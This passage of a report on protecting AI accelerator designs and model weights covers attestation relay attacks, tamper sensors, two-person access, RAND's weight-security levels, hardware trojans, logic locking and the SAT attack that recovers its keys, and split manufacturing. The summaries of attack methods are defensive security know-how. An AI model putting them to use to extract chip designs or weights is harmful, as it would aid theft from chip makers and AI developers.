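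Attestation also doesn't show where a machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on an attack in which a customer checks a genuine server but the attacker redirects the connection to a compromised one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack.

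Several proposals therefore add a check on who operates the machine. Chuang and colleagues suggest that customers accept only specific processors known to be in secure buildings. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that the organisation running a machine vouch for it. *Attestable Audit* (2026) recommends using a neutral cloud provider with no reason to cheat either side.

Such checks would reject a processor that an attacker has bought and taken apart at home. They wouldn't stop a technician inside an approved data centre, and they make security depend partly on trusting the provider again.

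### Locks, sensors and two-person access

Providers have a good chance of noticing an interposer attack, because the attacker normally has to switch off the server and remove a memory module. A switch on the lid can record when the server was opened, and the provider can keep any server that restarted unexpectedly out of service until someone has inspected it. These measures cost little, but an attacker who works during a scheduled repair could evade them.

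Banks keep their most important cryptographic keys in hardware security modules, small sealed devices that erase the keys if someone cuts through the casing. A whole GPU server would be difficult to seal this way. An eight-GPU server can give off more than 10 kilowatts of heat, so it needs large openings for air or pipes for coolant, and technicians have to replace parts regularly. Locked racks with sensors and cameras are more practical.

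Many secure sites require two people to be present whenever someone opens a machine. If one technician in 100 would take a bribe, both technicians would take it in about one of every 10,000 randomly chosen pairs. The advantage disappears if technicians can choose their own partners or if one of them waits outside.

RAND's 2024 report on model weights goes further. For SL5, its highest security level, it proposed completely isolated networks, physical limits on how fast data can leave, and special hardware that holds the weights but releases only the model's answers. The speed limits would protect chip designs less well because the designs are much smaller than the weights. Copying a model with a trillion 16-bit weights through a link limited to one million bits a second would take about six months. Copying the RTL of a large accelerator, at the earlier rough estimate of 800 million bits,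 would take about 13 minutes. The research know-how covered by RAND's 2026 follow-up is smaller still, since a valuable idea may fit in a sentence.

### Tracking boards from the factory to the shredder

The key in a GPU's fuses also works as a serial number that is hard to fake. A provider can check it when a board arrives, after each repair and before disposal. If a board disappears, NVIDIA could revoke its certificate so that customers' software would reject it. Revocation wouldn't stop a thief from cutting the chip open.

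Destroying old boards protects the data in their storage and firmware chips. It also protects the layout of chips that outsiders can't easily buy, such as Google's TPU, but does little to protect the layout of chips on general sale, such as NVIDIA GPUs. Ordinary shredding may not be enough, because a two-millimetre-square fragment of an advanced chip could still contain 400 million transistors. Grinding or melting the silicon is safer.

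Hardware can also arrive compromised. Lee and colleagues warn that someone at a factory or a supplier of ready-made circuit blocks could add a hidden malicious circuit, or hardware trojan. If the trojan activates only under rare conditions, normal factory tests may miss it. Attestation would probably miss it too, because the chip would still have a genuine key and approved firmware. A designer can cut open a few chips and compare them with the layout, but a cloud provider that buys from NVIDIA doesn't have the layout.

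### Limiting access to design files

Chip companies can give engineers access only to the blocks they work on, and keep RTL and layouts on central servers that engineers use through a remote screen without downloading anything. Such access limits would have reduced what Linwei Ding, a software engineer, could copy. They work less well for the engineers who assemble and simulate the whole chip, who need most of the files at once.

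Monitoring software has to inspect content as well as file transfers, or it could miss copies like Ding's PDFs. It can't detect a phone pointed at a screen. Companies can ban phones from design rooms, though they have less control over people working from home. They can also display a faint pattern on each screen that identifies the user, so they can trace a leaked photograph.

Suppliers often encrypt the RTL of blocks they sell to other designers. In 2017, Animesh Chhotaray and colleagues showed that weaknesses in the industry's standard for this encryption could let an attacker recover the original RTL. Encrypted firmware has a similar limit, because every chip must be able to decrypt it. The attack on AMD's start-up process used the processor itself to decrypt the firmware.

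### Hiding the design from the factory

Logic locking is meant to make a stolen layout useless. The designer adds gates controlled by a secret key, and the circuit gives wrong results without the key. The factory makes the chips without knowing the key, and the designer loads it into each chip afterwards.

In 2015, Pramod Subramanyan, Sayak Ray and Sharad Malik showed that an attacker with the locked circuit and one working chip can often find the key. Their program finds an input for which the possible keys give different outputs, tries it on the working chip, and discards every key that gives the wrong output. If each test ruled out half the remaining keys, 128 tests would be enough to find a 128-bit key. The program unlocked 418 of 441 test circuits.

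Designers responded with locks in which each test rules out very few keys. For this to work, a wrong key must give the right answer for almost every input, so a thief who used one would have a chip that nearly always worked. That may be good enough for an AI accelerator, because neural networks tolerate occasional small errors.

These attacks are harder on a complete chip because the attacker has to control and observe the locked part of the circuit. Attackers usually do this through wiring that the factory uses for testing, which the designer can disable.

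Split manufacturing hides part of the layout instead. One factory makes the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring, and another adds the upper layers, so the first factory never sees all the connections. However, design software usually places connected gates close together, which helps an attacker guess the missing connections. In 2013, Jeyavijayan Rajendran, Ozgur Sinanoglu and Ramesh Karri used this to correctly guess 96% of them in test circuits. At that rate, an attacker would still get 40,000 connections wrong in a design with a million hidden ones, which could cause them a lot of trouble.

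Split manufacturing doesn't protect against someone who buys the finished chip and images all its layers. It would also be difficult to use for a leading accelerator, since few factories could add precise wiring to another company's unfinished chips. No maker of a leading AI chip appears to have said publicly that it uses either technique to protect its whole design.

### Matching protection to the secret

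| Layer of the design | Most useful protection | Who could still get it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and microarchitecture | Access by project; monitoring of copying | Engineers who remember the details when they change jobs |
| RTL | Access by block; remote screens without downloads | Engineers who assemble the whole chip, or someone with their passwords |
| Layout | Access controls at the designer and factory; destruction of chips that are not on sale | A laboratory with a finished chip |
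| Factory process | Access controls at the factory and its equipment suppliers | Factory staff |
| Firmware | Access controls for the source code; encryption of the distributed files | Someone who takes over one chip's start-up |
| Firmware signing keys | A hardware security module; two people to approve each signature | Two dishonest approvers |
| Compiler, links and cluster software | Access by project; monitoring of copying | The engineers who maintain them |

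The table omits confidential computing because it protects customers' code and data on a chip, not the chip's design. An engineer with access to the design's register-transfer level (RTL) code can copy it without entering a data centre.
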